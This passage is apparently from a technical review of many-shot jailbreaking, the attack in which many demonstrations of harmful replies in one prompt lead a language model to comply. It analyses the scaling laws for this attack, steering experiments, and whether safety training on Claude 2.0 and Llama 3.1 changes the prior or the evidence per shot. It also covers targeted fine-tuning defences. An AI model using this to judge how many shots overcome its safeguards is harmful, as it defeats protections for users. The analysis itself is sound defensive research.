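Dividing this by n, the ideal learner's total, gives a discount of [A / (1 − β)]·n^(−β). Multiplying the ideal learner's evidence by the discount gives g·n^(1−β), with g = A/(1 − β). Bigelow and colleagues introduce the discount to match the power laws that earlier researchers had measured, and it doesn't follow from Bayes' theorem.

The discount makes the prior much more important. The log odds reach zero at

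n\* = (−b/g)^(1/(1−β))

With β = 0, lowering the prior from 0.01 to 0.0001 doubles the turning point, for example from 17 shots to 34. With β = 0.5, the same change quadruples it, from 17 to 68. A developer whose training lowers only the prior would therefore gain more protection under this law than under Arora and colleagues' version, although a long enough prompt would still overcome it.

Despite its origin, the law doesn't produce a power law for the NLL. Once p is close to 1, the NLL is approximately e^(−b − g·n^(1−β)), which eventually falls faster than any power of n. In the example with a prior of 0.01, β = 0.5 and a turning point at 17 shots, the NLL drops by a factor of 40 between 64 and 128 shots and by a factor of 185 between 128 and 256. Under a power law with no floor, every doubling would divide the NLL by the same factor, the pattern Anil and colleagues describe for yes-or-no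 questions. Bigelow and colleagues fitted probabilities, and on that scale both patterns look like a curve that has reached 100%, so their data provide little evidence for one over the other.

### Steering a model along the curve

Bigelow and colleagues' main experiment used activation steering, which changes a model's behaviour by adding a fixed vector to its internal vectors at one layer as it processes text, without altering its prompt or weights. To find a vector for a trait such as narcissism, they ran the model on questions followed by the answer that matches the trait and averaged its internal vectors. They then subtracted the average for the opposite answers. Adding the resulting vector should push the model towards the trait, and subtracting it should push the model away.

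Suppose that the model's log odds for the trait are a weighted sum of the numbers in its internal vector. Adding the steering vector with strength m then changes the log odds by a fixed amount, a·m, whatever the prompt contains:

ln[p / (1 − p)] = a·m + b + g·n^(1−β)

Since m appears only alongside b, steering should have the same effect as changing the prior. Plotted against n^(1−β), the learning curve should shift left for positive m and right for negative m. The evidence from each shot should stay the same.

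The tests used the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B, with five sets of 1,000 statements. For each statement, the model answered "yes" or "no" to whether it would say it. Three sets cover psychopathy, Machiavellianism and narcissism, and the other two cover moral nihilism and the belief that life has no meaning. In each set, the answer that matches the trait is "yes" for half of the statements and "no" for the other half. The prompts contained between 0 and 128 shots.

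To check the law's predictions, they held out a tenth of the steering strengths at a time, fitted the four constants to the rest, and predicted the model's behaviour at the held-out strengths.

| Model | Correlation for held-out probabilities | Correlation for turning points |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.97 | 0.97 |

A larger model, Llama 3.1 70B, adopted the traits after only a few shots, and the correlation for its held-out probabilities was also 0.98. The law also fit other kinds of task. The correlation was 0.96 when a model had to learn reshuffled labels for positive, neutral and negative sentences, but it was lower, at 0.87, for traits that models already tend to show, such as an interest in science.

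These high correlations are easier to achieve than they sound. The researchers held out steering strengths but kept the full range of shots in the fit, so the test measures how well the law predicts behavior at a strength between two known ones. It doesn't measure how well the law predicts behavior for prompts longer than any in the data. Many of the probabilities are also near 0 or 1, so a law that puts the jump in roughly the right place will correlate well even if its predictions in between are some way off.

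The steering results are still better evidence than a good fit to a single curve. Steering changed one thing inside a model, and the whole curve moved as the law predicted, with the same g and β at every steering strength. So at least one kind of change to a real model acts like a change in the prior. Safety training may not act the same way, since it can change every layer, while steering adds the same vector at only one.

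The additive rule fails when steering is too strong. Beyond a threshold that depends on the trait, stronger steering stops raising the probability of the matching answer, and the probability moves towards 50% even when the prompt contains many shots. For Llama 3.1 8B, the rule held for strengths from about −3 to 3 on the first three traits but only from −1.5 to 1.5 on the two nihilistic ones. Narcissism responded least to both steering and demonstrations, and had the latest turning point. Steering had no clear effect on another model, phi-4-mini. It usually worked only at one or a few layers, which the researchers had to find by trial and error.

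### Testing the law on harmful requests

The results on yes-or-no questions don't show whether the law also describes replies to openly harmful requests. The success rates that Anil and colleagues published for Claude 2.0 allow a rough check. If β is between 0 and 1, each doubling of the number of shots, n, should raise the log odds of a harmful reply by more than the previous doubling, because n^(1−β) grows by a larger step each time. At β = 0.5, each step should be about 1.4 times the one before. The table shows the actual rise in the log odds.

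| Category | From 32 to 64 shots | From 64 to 128 shots |
|---|---|---|
| Deception | 0.95 | 0.59 |
| Discrimination | 1.72 | 1.29 |
| Illegal or regulated goods | 1.23 | 0.38 |
| Violent or hateful | 1.36 | 0.94 |

The second step is smaller in all four categories, the opposite of what the law predicts. Each rate is based on 256 replies, so chance could easily explain this in one category but is unlikely to explain it in all four.

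This doesn't refute the law for a single request, since pooling requests with different priors flattens the average curve here too. Claude 2.0 might also refuse some requests at any prompt length, which would keep the success rate below 100%, whereas under the law p eventually reaches 1. Either way, a developer who fitted the law to early data and applied it to the average success rate would have predicted too fast a rise. Good forecasts for harmful requests would require fitting groups of similar requests separately or adding a constant for the upper limit.

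### A fit to newer multimodal models

*Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting* (Zhang, Mistry and colleagues, 2026) measured success rates on seven more recent models that accept both images and text, including OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash. Another model, GPT-5, judged the replies. The success rate rose with the number of demonstrations in every model. With text-only attacks, going from 0 to 12 demonstrations raised the rate from 10.8% to 46.9% for GPT-5.4 and from 19.3% to 50.5% for Gemini 3.5 Flash.

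A logistic law models the log odds of success as a weighted sum of the number of harmful demonstrations and three other features of the prompt. When fitted to some of the measurements, it predicted the rest with a root mean squared error of 3.54 percentage points and a mean absolute error of 3.07. It was about equally accurate for attacks through images, text and both.

This is a more direct test than a correlation because it gives the error in the quantity a developer cares about. It also shows that the steady growth isn't limited to models from 2023. But the longest prompts had only 12 demonstrations, so the result can't support a forecast for prompts with hundreds. The requests were adversarially altered, which helps explain why success rates were already between 11% and 42% with no demonstrations. Because the rates start so high, the results cover only the upper part of the curve for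 a plain many-shot jailbreak.

Later demonstrations also seem to add less. In all 21 combinations of model and attack type, the first four demonstrations raised the log odds of success more than the next four did. For text attacks on GPT-5.4, the rise was 1.22 for the first four and 0.30 for the next four. The law gives every demonstration the same weight, but its other terms can account for the initial jump, because features such as the share of harmful demonstrations also change when the first demonstrations are added. The law's accuracy therefore does not prove that each demonstration contributes equal evidence.

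### What a good fit can settle

Curve fitting shows that the attack's success grows smoothly and predictably over the measured range in models from several companies. It can also rule out a specific formula. For example, Claude 2.0's success rates did not approach a limit with an error proportional to 1/n. Curve fitting is much less useful for choosing between similarly shaped formulas with two or three adjustable constants.

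Data inside the measured range may do little to distinguish one scaling law from another. As a made-up example, suppose a model gives harmful replies 0.1% of the time with 16 shots and 1% of the time with 64. The table compares three laws that pass through both points. In the first, the log odds of a harmful reply rise linearly with the number of shots, as in the simplest Bayesian law. In the second, they rise linearly with its square root, as in Bigelow and colleagues' law with β = 0.5. In the third, they rise linearly with its logarithm.

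| Log odds rise with | Rate at 16 shots | Rate at 32 shots | Rate at 64 shots | Shots needed for a rate of 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| n | 0.1% | 0.22% | 1% | 159 |
| √n | 0.1% | 0.26% | 1% | 254 |
| ln n | 0.1% | 0.32% | 1% | 1,007 |

At 32 shots, the laws' predictions differ by at most 0.1 percentage points, and a researcher would need around ten thousand sampled replies to distinguish the first law from the third. Yet the third law predicts that it takes more than six times as many shots before half of the replies are harmful. All three would have excellent NRMSEs on the measured points.

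Reading the probabilities directly makes small differences easier to see, but it brings back the problem of fixed wording for open-ended requests. Longer prompts would make the laws easier to tell apart, as would fitting each law to short prompts and scoring it only on longer ones.

Passing such a test wouldn't be enough to identify the mechanism behind a law. The square-root law could describe a Bayesian learner that discounts later evidence, a model whose attention spreads thinly over many shots, or a mixture of requests that each follow a steeper curve. These explanations predict different results when researchers reorder the shots, fit each request separately or change the model's internal vectors. The steering experiment changed those vectors, and its result supports a model in which influences on behaviour add in log odds. Bayesian inference has that property, but so does any system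 that sums weighted signals before turning them into a probability.

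## Models compared before and after general safety training

To see how safety training changed a model, researchers need to measure the same model before and after training. Two groups did this for general safety training, which doesn't specifically include many-shot prompts. Anil and colleagues plotted the power law at several points during training. Arora and colleagues fitted the Bayesian law to one of Meta's Llama models before and after all of its post-training, the stages that turn a pretrained model into an assistant.

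### Power laws tracked through training

Anil and colleagues trained models to be helpful, harmless and honest, using supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning on conversations between people and an AI assistant. For the dataset in which the misbehaviour is insulting the user, they plotted five snapshots of supervised fine-tuning, from 10% to 100% of the run, and five of reinforcement learning, from 20% to 80%. For deception, they plotted three snapshots of reinforcement learning, at 30%, 70% and 100%.

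In all three cases, the intercept rose as training went on, but the exponent did not fall. Anil and colleagues also saw no significant shift in the floor. They conclude that more training of the same kind would not defend a model at every prompt length.

The series of snapshots is more convincing than a single comparison. If training were slowly weakening in-context learning, the lines should flatten from one snapshot to the next, and they don't. However, none of the plotted snapshots comes from before the run began, so the plots would not show a change in the exponent during the first tenth of supervised fine-tuning, when a model's behaviour may change fastest.

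Anil and colleagues write in the caption to the plots that training decreases the intercept, but in the main text that it increases the intercept. The main text is right, since a less likely harmful reply has a higher NLL. The caption probably refers to the probability of a harmful reply, which training decreases.

### The temperature check

Reinforcement learning can raise the NLL of a prepared reply without making the model less likely to misbehave. It tends to concentrate probability on the model's most likely tokens, leaving less for the others. A model without safety training wrote the prepared replies, so many of their tokens are not the trained model's top predictions.

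Researchers describe this sharpness with a temperature. A model divides its scores for the possible next tokens by the temperature before turning them into probabilities, so a low temperature exaggerates the differences between scores. If a token scores 5 below the top-scoring token and the other tokens have negligible probability, its NLL is about 5 at a temperature of 1 and about 10 at 0.5. For a reply made up of such unlikely tokens, halving the temperature roughly doubles the NLL at any number of shots. This would raise the intercept and leave the exponent unchanged, which is the pattern that Anil and colleagues attribute to safety training.

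To test this explanation, they measured the NLL of the prepared insults under Claude 2.0 at six temperatures from 0.7 to 1.9. If training had only sharpened the model's predictions, a higher temperature should have brought the curve back down to where it was before. The best temperature, 1.3, lowered the intercept only slightly compared with its rise during reinforcement learning, so uniform sharpening explains little of the rise.

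The check doesn't account for training's effect on a model's style, which no single temperature can reverse. A model that has learned to write long, polite paragraphs may give a low probability to a curt insult written by someone else, even when it would insult the user in its own words.

Judging by the success rates, style seems to matter a great deal here. The finished Claude 2.0 insulted users more than half the time from about eight shots on. When the chance of an insult on a question is above one half, unwillingness adds less than 0.7 to the NLL. Suppose that reinforcement learning raised the average NLL at eight shots by 20, which would fit easily within the plotted range of 100 to 160. If unwillingness on 40% of the questions caused all of this rise, it would have to add 50 to the NLL of each, and the chance of any insult on those questions would have to be around 10⁻²². A change in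 wording is a much more plausible cause of most of the rise. The unchanged slope on this dataset may then largely reflect how fast the model learns to imitate the prepared insults.

This objection applies less to the deception results. Claude 2.0 rarely gave deceptive help with eight shots or fewer, so training had clearly made it unwilling. But the prepared replies for deception are longer, with NLLs above 500, so wording can affect the NLLs even more.

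### Reading a slope from a narrow range

The deception curves all have NLLs between roughly 510 and 570. Even a curve that fell from the top of this range to the bottom between 2 and 32 shots would have a slope of only about −0.04. When slopes are this shallow, quite different effects of training produce almost the same plot.

The table gives a made-up example. Before training, the curve is a power law with an exponent of 0.03 and no floor. The other rows show three ways training could raise the NLL at two shots from 548 to 587. The last column gives the number of shots needed to bring the NLL back down to 505, its value at 32 shots before training.

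| Effect of training | 2 shots | 8 shots | 32 shots | Shots needed to reach 505 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 548 | 526 | 505 | 32 |
| Intercept rises by 7% | 587 | 563 | 540 | about 305 |
| Floor rises from 0 to 38.4 | 587 | 565 | 543 | about 450 |
| Intercept rises by 6.6%, exponent falls by a fifth | 587 | 568 | 549 | about 1,070 |

At 32 shots, a higher intercept and a higher floor give values that differ by 3, about half a percent. These data therefore only weakly support Anil and colleagues' finding of no significant shift in the floor, although a higher floor is one of the two changes they would want from a defence. The fall in the exponent is easier to see because it moves the last point by 9, about a seventh of the plotted range. It also matters more because it more than triples the number of shots needed.

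A slope measured over a narrow range can still be precise. Anil and colleagues used 512 questions from each category of forbidden request, and because their averages at 2 and 32 shots share most of their answers, much of the variation between questions cancels. They may well have been able to detect a 20% fall in the slope. But they don't report the fitted exponents for each snapshot or any margin of error, so readers have to judge from the plots whether "does not decrease" means equal to within 5% or 30%.

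The plots of general safety training cover only insults and deception. The yes-or-no personality questions would have given a clearer test. Their NLLs span several powers of ten, so a change in slope would be obvious, and the wording of the reply could not affect the result.

### Llama 3.1 8B before and after post-training

Arora and colleagues compared Llama 3.1 8B Base, which has only been pretrained, with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which has also gone through Meta's post-training. They gave both models many-shot prompts from the six datasets they had used on other released models, and fitted the two-task Bayesian law to each curve. This comparison includes the start of post-training, which Anthropic's snapshots miss. Each measurement is the probability of a one-word answer, a letter or a fixed three-word opening, rather than of a long prepared reply.

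According to the fits, Instruct has a lower prior for unsafe behaviour than Base on the jailbreak set and the three persona sets. With enough shots, however, the posterior weight of the unsafe behaviour saturates in both versions. Arora and colleagues conclude that post-training only reduces the prior probability of harmful behaviour and does not change the model's ability to learn it from the prompt. They suggest that developers may use too little compute for post-training, relative to pretraining, to change what the model has learned about each task. They did not test this explanation on Llama.

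The fitted constants in the paper's appendix show a more complicated pattern. The persona rows have two in-task probabilities because each fit covers both the trait and its opposite.

| Dataset | K, Base | K, Instruct | P+, Base | P+, Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak set | 0.015 | 0.035 | 0.85 | 0.39 |
| Machiavellianism | 0.160 | 0.067 | 0.62 and 0.61 | 1.00 and 0.99 |
| Narcissism | 0.109 | 0.026 | 0.62 and 0.53 | 1.00 and 0.98 |
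| Psychopathy | 0.155 | 0.064 | 0.61 and 0.63 | 1.00 and 0.99 |
| CREAK | 0.399 | 0.222 | 0.53 | 0.89 |
| LogiQA | 0.033 | 1.539 | 0.23 | 0.39 |

K and P+ differ substantially between Base and Instruct in every row, but they would be the same if post-training changed only the prior. In their experiments on synthetic data, Arora and colleagues treated a shift in any constant other than the prior as a sign that training had changed the model's knowledge of a task. By that standard, these fits contradict their conclusion.

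The changes also differ in direction across datasets. On the jailbreak set, K more than doubles and the in-task probability falls by more than half. On the persona sets, K falls by 58% to 76%, while the in-task probability rises from about 0.6 to nearly 1. If K is taken at face value, post-training made Llama learn harmful compliance faster and bad character traits more slowly.

### From efficiency to evidence per shot

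K alone can't be read this way. The evidence per shot, K·ln(P+/P−), is the safer comparison, but it depends on the off-task probability, P−. Arora and colleagues don't list P− or tabulate the priors, which appear only as the starting points of the plotted posteriors. Some rough limits are still possible.

On the psychopathy set, the only sensible answers are "yes" and "no". When Instruct follows one of the two behaviours, it gives the matching answer with a probability of 0.985, which leaves at most 0.015 for the opposite answer. If P− is 0.015 when the prompt demonstrates the other behaviour, the evidence per shot is 0.064 × ln(1/0.015), or about 0.27. For Base, P+ is 0.607 and P− is 0.368, so the same calculation gives 0.155 × ln(0.607/0.368), or about 0.08. On these assumptions, each shot provides more than three times as much evidence after post-training, even though K has fallen by 59%.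 The other two persona sets give similar ratios.

This estimate is fragile because Base may put some of its probability on words other than "yes" and "no", and the fitting procedure does not require the two behaviours to account for all of it. If P− for Base were 0.11 instead of 0.368, the evidence per shot would be the same before and after safety training. The published constants are compatible with both faster learning and no change, and the fall in K doesn't show that learning slowed.

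On the jailbreak set, nothing limits P− as directly. But if P− was the same in both versions, the evidence per shot was higher in Instruct for any P− below about 0.22. With P− at 0.001, for example, the evidence per shot rises from 0.10 to 0.21. To cancel the increase, post-training would have had to raise P− greatly, for example from one in a million to one in a thousand. That seems unlikely, since P− is the chance of a compliant opening when the model is not following the harmful pattern, and safety training should lower it. The fit is therefore weak evidence for Wolf and colleagues' conjecture that safety training makes harmful behaviour less likely at first but makes each piece of evidence for it count more.

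The practical difference can be large. Suppose that P− is 0.001 and that post-training cut the prior on the jailbreak set from 0.1 to 0.001 (both priors are made up). The turning point would move from about 22 shots to about 68 with the constants for Base, but only to about 33 with those for Instruct. A developer who assumed that training had changed only the prior would expect a delay of about 46 shots, roughly four times the 11 that the fitted constants imply. They would also expect the probability of the harmful opening to level off at 85%, although the fitted limit for Instruct is 39%.

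This lower limit could reflect a real drop in compliance, similar to the way heavy fine-tuning on synthetic data lowered the in-task probabilities of the suppressed sources. But Instruct may also have learned to begin compliant answers with different words, which the measure would miss. The prompts also may not have reached the point where the curve levels off. They filled an 8,000-token window, and the fits used only the first 90% of it. If the curve was still rising there, the value of 0.39 is partly an extrapolation.

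### What else differs between Base and Instruct

The two harmless datasets can serve as controls. The task in CREAK is to judge whether statements about well-known people and things are true, and nobody trains a model to avoid learning this task from examples. The fits for CREAK still change in the same way as those for the persona sets, with a lower K and a much higher in-task probability. This suggests that the changes on the persona sets come mostly from instruction tuning in general. Post-training teaches a model both to answer questions in the requested format and to refuse harmful requests, and comparing Base with Instruct can't separate the two effects.

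Arora and colleagues also report that Base got worse as prompts grew longer and that Instruct learned better from examples overall, except on the jailbreak set. The decline in Base probably distorts its constants. The fitted law can only rise with the number of shots, so it cannot match both the early rise and the later fall. This lowers the estimate of P+, and it may raise the estimate of K because the fitted curve reaches its low plateau early. Some of the apparent effect of post-training on the persona sets would then come from correcting a weakness in the pretrained model.

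The prompt format is another difference. In their main comparison of released models, Arora and colleagues wrote the prompts in each model's chat template, the labels that mark who is speaking. Models learn this format during post-training. If Base was given the same template, it had to learn an unfamiliar format along with the behaviour, and if it was given plain text, the two versions received different prompts. The experiments with altered speaker labels on Claude 2.0 suggest that format can considerably affect the height of a curve.

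LogiQA shows how much a fitted constant can vary when the data barely constrain it. The questions have four options, so guessing gives the right answer a probability of about 0.25. The in-task probability for Base is 0.23, so it learned almost nothing from the examples. For Instruct, all four formulas that Arora and colleagues compared have an error of 0.1278, as would happen if each fit were nearly the same flat line. A flat line is compatible with any K, so the 46-fold increase in K from 0.033 to 1.539 is almost certainly meaningless.

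### What survives of the claim

Arora and colleagues could reply that LogiQA supports their position. If K can change 46-fold for no good reason, then a twofold rise or a threefold fall on other datasets is no evidence that post-training changed how the model learns. They fitted the constants with an optimiser that minimises squared error and kept the best result. When many combinations of K, P+ and P− fit almost equally well, this procedure returns only one of them. They give no uncertainty intervals for the constants, so the tables don't show which changes are real.

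The saturation doesn't depend on K. On the persona sets, the raw probabilities show, without any scaling law, that Instruct ends up giving the demonstrated answer almost every time, for both the trait and its opposite. Post-training did not stop Llama from picking up a bad character trait from its prompt. If anything, Instruct adopted the traits more completely than Base did.

This reply is a convincing defence of the finding that post-training fails to prevent the attack, but not of the stronger claim that post-training changes only the prior. If K is too uncertain to show a change, it is also too uncertain to show that nothing changed. Saturation doesn't show this either, because a model that learned at half the speed, or a tenth, would also saturate in a long enough prompt. On the jailbreak set, saturation is even weaker evidence for the claim, since the fitted weight of the harmful behaviour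 can approach 1 while the probability of the harmful opening levels off at 39%.

The results from Anthropic offer some independent support because they come from different models, a different formula and a different kind of reply. They suggest that the slope did not fall much during most of a training run. But an unchanged exponent in the power law is not the same as unchanged evidence per shot in the Bayesian law, and the Anthropic plots do not separate a model's willingness to comply from its choice of wording. Together, the two studies make it unlikely that the general safety training of 2023 and 2024 greatly slowed the learning of harmful behaviour from prompts, though moderate changes in either direction remain possible.

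### A test that could confirm it

A better test would compare the evidence per shot before and after training and give an interval for the ratio. Yes-or-no questions are a good place to start, because the log odds of the harmful answer can be plotted against the number of shots. If training changes only the prior, the lines for the two versions should be parallel until they level off at the same height. Slower learning would make the post-training line less steep, while a lower in-task probability would make it level off sooner.

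The intervals would be easy to compute. Arora and colleagues built 50 prompts for each dataset in their main comparison. A researcher could draw 50 prompts from such a set at random, allowing repeats, refit the law, and do this a thousand times to see how much the evidence per shot varies. An interval from 0.9 to 1.1 for the ratio would support the claim that in-context learning is intact, whereas one from 0.3 to 3 would be too wide to support or refute it.

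Both versions would need to be tested on the same questions and shots in the same order, once in the chat template and once as plain text, to show the effect of the format. The comparison should also include a harmless task, tested the same way. If instruction tuning doubles the evidence per shot on ordinary questions but leaves it unchanged on harmful ones, safety training may have held back the learning of harmful behaviour, which a comparison without the harmless task would miss. Snapshots from each stage of post-training would help separate the effects of refusal training from those of the rest.

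Finally, the test would have to cover several pairs of models, since a result from a single pair might depend on one company's training recipe. Llama 3.1 8B would be a natural first choice. Ackerman and Panickssery found that the power law also holds for the Instruct version, so fitting both laws to both versions on the same prompts would show whether a change in the prior and a change in the intercept are the same effect. For open-ended requests, the test should also include judged replies, because the probabilities alone can't show whether a lower limit for a fixed opening phrase means more refusals or just different first words.

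## Training models directly against many-shot prompts

If general safety training doesn't make a model learn harmful behaviour from a prompt more slowly, a developer can train the model directly to reply harmlessly to many-shot prompts. Two teams with one member in common tried this and got conflicting results. Anil and colleagues at Anthropic found that such training raised the intercept but left the exponent largely unchanged. Ackerman and Panickssery found that it flattened the curve, and that on some datasets extra shots no longer made harmful replies more likely.

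### Targeted training at Anthropic

For supervised fine-tuning, Anil and colleagues used prompts of 1 to 10 shots. The questions in the shots, the answers in the shots and the final question could each be benign or harmful, which gave eight kinds of prompt, and the team paired all of them with benign replies. They then measured NLLs on prompts of up to 30 shots, at five points between the start of training and about 1.07 billion tokens.

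As training went on, a harmful reply became less likely at any given number of shots. But adding shots still raised its probability about as fast as before. This was true both for shots with harmful questions and for shots with harmful answers to innocent questions.

The team also tried reinforcement learning on a smaller Claude 2.0 model that had not yet undergone it. They replaced the harmlessness prompts in the usual training mix with many-shot prompts of up to 10 shots. When the attack worked, a preference model (a model that scores replies) penalised the harmful answer. After 200 steps, the intercept was higher and the exponent was again unaffected. Increasing the share of many-shot prompts to as much as half of the mix made no qualitative difference.

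For benign replies, by contrast, the slope was close to zero after enough supervised fine-tuning, meaning that adding benign demonstrations no longer made a benign reply more likely. The model may have already learned what the demonstrations showed, which is a simpler explanation than training having switched off in-context learning for good behaviour only.

The Bayesian law could explain this. Suppose P+ is 0.8 and P− is 0.05. If the prior for benign behaviour is 0.5, the probability of the benign reply starts at 42.5%, and benign shots can raise it to 80%. If training increases that prior to 0.9999, the probability starts at about 80%, and benign shots add almost nothing. Harmful shots still provide as much evidence as before, so the harmful curve keeps rising. A change in the prior alone would therefore produce both results. This contrast is some of the best evidence from a real model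 for the prior-only claim.

The evidence is still limited because the plotted NLLs for harmful replies to harmful questions lie between about 250 and 330, so much of the slope could reflect the wording of the prepared answers. The reinforcement learning result was also less clear-cut, because the NLL of the benign replies rose during training. Anil and colleagues suggest that the model's style had moved away from that of the benign replies in the test.

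### Flatter slopes in Llama 3.1 8B

Ackerman and Panickssery fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on about 4,000 examples. Their many-shot prompts contained either 8 to 65 shots of insults to the user or 8 to 49 shots of answers to harmful questions. Each prompt ended in a harmless reply, and they trained the model only on that reply.

Half of these prompts labelled speakers with the model's usual role markers, and half used made-up ones. A company that hosts a model can strip the real markers from users' text, so a defence also has to work when the demonstrations use made-up markers. The rest of the training data was ordinary conversations and a few number-sequence puzzles, included to preserve the model's normal abilities.

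The tests used new examples from both training datasets and two further sets of harmful requests. The slopes in the table come from straight lines fitted on a log-log plot, and a negative slope means extra shots make the harmful reply more likely. The last two columns give the share of replies that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of two AI judges, rated appropriate for the longest prompts with the usual markers. These prompts had 48 shots, or 28 for harmful set 3.

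| Dataset | Slope before, made-up markers | Slope after, made-up markers | Slope after, usual markers | Appropriate before | Appropriate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insults (in training) | −0.013 | 0.005 | 0.001 | 4% | 100% |
| Harmful set 1 (in training) | −0.022 | −0.013 | −0.011 | 56% | 98% |
| Harmful set 2 | −0.003 | 0.003 | 0.010 | 71% | 99% |
| Harmful set 3 | −0.007 | 0.001 | 0.002 | 79% | 96% |

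The slope before fine-tuning was also −0.013 on insults with the usual markers. The second judge, GPT-4 Turbo, gave scores within three percentage points of these.

The judged replies are stronger evidence than the slopes because they don't depend on the wording of a prepared answer. But rare failures don't show up in them, because the model chose the most likely token at each step. A score of 98% or 100% means that a harmless reply had become the most likely one on nearly every question. Repeated sampling, as in the test by Angell and colleagues, might still have produced harmful replies.

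In a side experiment, Ackerman and Panickssery also trained the model to predict some of the bad answers inside the demonstrations, hoping that it would learn to distinguish the fake assistant from the real one. This flattened the slopes even further, but they dropped the method as too dangerous because the model might have been learning the bad behaviour itself. Part of the flattening could also have occurred because the model had already learned the style of these answers in training, which left it less to learn from the prompt.

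### Why the two results differ

The amount of training can't explain the difference. The 4,000 examples have at most 8,192 tokens each, so they total at most 33 million tokens, less than a thirtieth of what Anthropic's supervised run used.

The length of the training prompts is a more likely explanation. Anil and colleagues trained on up to 10 shots and tested on up to 30, so their defence had to work on prompts up to three times as long as those in training. Ackerman and Panickssery tested on no more than 48 shots, a length their training already covered. But if a model learned to resist only prompts of the lengths it had seen, Anil and colleagues' curves should have been flat up to 10 shots and fallen afterwards, and they describe no such bend.

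Prompt length could also matter because it affects the strength of the training signal. Let R be the total probability of harmful replies to a prompt. Supervised fine-tuning can reduce its loss by about −ln(1 − R) by eliminating those replies. That is 0.69 when R is 0.5 but only 0.001 when R is 0.001. Once short prompts rarely succeed, lowering R from one in a thousand to one in a million barely reduces the loss, even though the lower value would help against longer prompts. Reinforcement learning has the same problem, since the preference model can penalise only the harmful replies that the model produces. R stays high for longer during training on prompts with dozens of shots, so these prompts provide a stronger signal.

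Ackerman and Panickssery believe that the slope fell because their training prompts were varied. Half of the prompts used made-up markers, and they say that without these the fine-tuned model doesn't generalise beyond its training set. This is plausible, because a model that sees only one format can learn to recognise the format instead of the behaviour. But they give no slopes for a model trained without the made-up markers, so readers can't tell how much of the effect comes from variety and how much from length. Anthropic's data was varied in another way, with eight combinations of benign and harmful text.

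The models also respond differently to unfamiliar speaker labels. With Llama 3.1 8B, made-up labels stopped most of the attack before any fine-tuning. On the three harmful sets, the judges found 99% or 100% of the original model's replies appropriate at the longest prompts. Ackerman and Panickssery suspect that such a small model has trouble telling who is speaking when the labels are unfamiliar. Claude 2.0 had no such trouble, and new labels if anything made the attack on it more effective. Larger models also tend to learn faster from their prompts, so a defense that works on an 8-billion-parameter model may be too weak for a frontier model.

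A difference in measurement probably explains less of the conflict. If every reply were equally long, dividing the NLL by length, as only Ackerman and Panickssery do, would rescale the curve without changing its exponent. When lengths vary, it gives long replies less weight. Suppose that extra shots lower the NLL of a 400-token reply from 400 to 360 and leave that of a 20-token reply at 40. The average NLL falls by 9%, from 220 to 200, while the average per-token NLL falls by only 3%, from 1.5 to 1.45. But each team used the same measure before and after training, and the judged replies improved as well, so the choice of measure can't explain the whole conflict.

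A researcher could settle most of this with a single model by fine-tuning four versions of it, on short or long prompts with or without made-up markers, and comparing them at the same prompt lengths with the same judge. Repeating the comparison on a larger model would show whether model size affects the results.

### How much a flat curve proves

Training that changed only the prior could produce a flat curve up to 48 shots. For example, suppose the Bayesian law holds with P+ = 0.8, P− = 0.05 and evidence of 0.277 per shot, and training cuts the prior to one in 100 million. The probability of the demonstrated reply is then 5.0% with no shots and 5.4% with 48, which would look flat, but it reaches 78% by 80 shots.

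A higher floor could also have flattened the slopes, since Ackerman and Panickssery fitted straight lines without a separate floor term. This ambiguity matters less to a developer than the possibility that the prior is extremely low, in which case the attack returns suddenly once the prompt is long enough.

The result on harmful set 2 is harder to reconcile with the claim that training changes only the prior. With the usual markers, the slope became positive, so extra demonstrations made the harmful reply slightly less likely. If each shot counts as evidence for the demonstrated behaviour, a lower prior can delay the rise in the harmful reply's probability but can't reverse it. Every many-shot prompt in the training data ended in a harmless reply, so the model may have learned to treat a long run of bad answers as a cue to give a harmless one. In that case, training would have changed the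 evidence each shot provides, and even reversed its sign. The effect is small, however, and it was measured by the NLL of prepared replies, so a drift in the model's wording at longer prompts could also produce it.

On harmful set 1, which was part of the training data, the slope remained negative. Ackerman and Panickssery expect harmful replies to return on this set at around 256 shots, or about 32,000 tokens. They get this figure by extending the slope until the NLL per token falls to about 1.0, where they estimate that jailbreaks begin. Extending the whole fitted line instead gives about 550 shots. The threshold is also doubtful, because with made-up markers the original model's NLL was already below 1.0 at 48 shots, yet both judges still rated 99% of its replies appropriate.

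Ackerman and Panickssery stopped at 48 shots because they took the model's context window to be 8,192 tokens. Meta designed Llama 3.1 for 128,000, so a researcher could check the forecast directly. They suggest that if the attack returned at greater lengths, fine-tuning on longer prompts might be enough to stop it. If protection extends only as far as the training prompts, a developer would have to train on prompts that fill the window, which takes a lot of compute at a million tokens.

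### The cost to in-context learning

The Llama experiment is evidence that an effective defence doesn't have to damage in-context learning in general. That was a risk because the jailbreak may rely on the same mechanism as ordinary in-context learning, as Anil and colleagues suspect.

Ackerman and Panickssery tested in-context learning with an abstract task. Each example was a string of 16 ones and zeros followed by 16 labels, each "even" or "odd". The prompt contained no instructions, so the model could learn the rule only from the examples. With 1 to 64 examples, the fine-tuned model did almost exactly as well as the original.

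The fine-tuned model also kept its other abilities. On OR-Bench, which tests whether models refuse too much, it refused significantly fewer harmless requests that look harmful, and it refused truly harmful ones at least as often as before. Its average score on MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades conversations out of 10, went from 7.85 to 7.73, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Fine-tuning made replies in long harmless conversations somewhat worse. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet compared the two models' replies on one set of these conversations, it chose the original model's reply in 52% of cases and the fine-tuned model's in 23%. The fine-tuned model explained less and used fewer lists. Ackerman and Panickssery expect that adding more, and more varied, ordinary conversations to the training data would reduce the problem.

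The evidence on in-context learning is narrow, because it comes from one artificial task involving ones and zeros, and the training data included similar number puzzles. A harder test would use harmless tasks that look like the attack. For example, a moderator might give a model hundreds of abusive comments, each with the correct label, and ask it to label the next. A model that had learned to treat any prompt full of harmful text as an attack could fail at this while still doing well on the artificial task.

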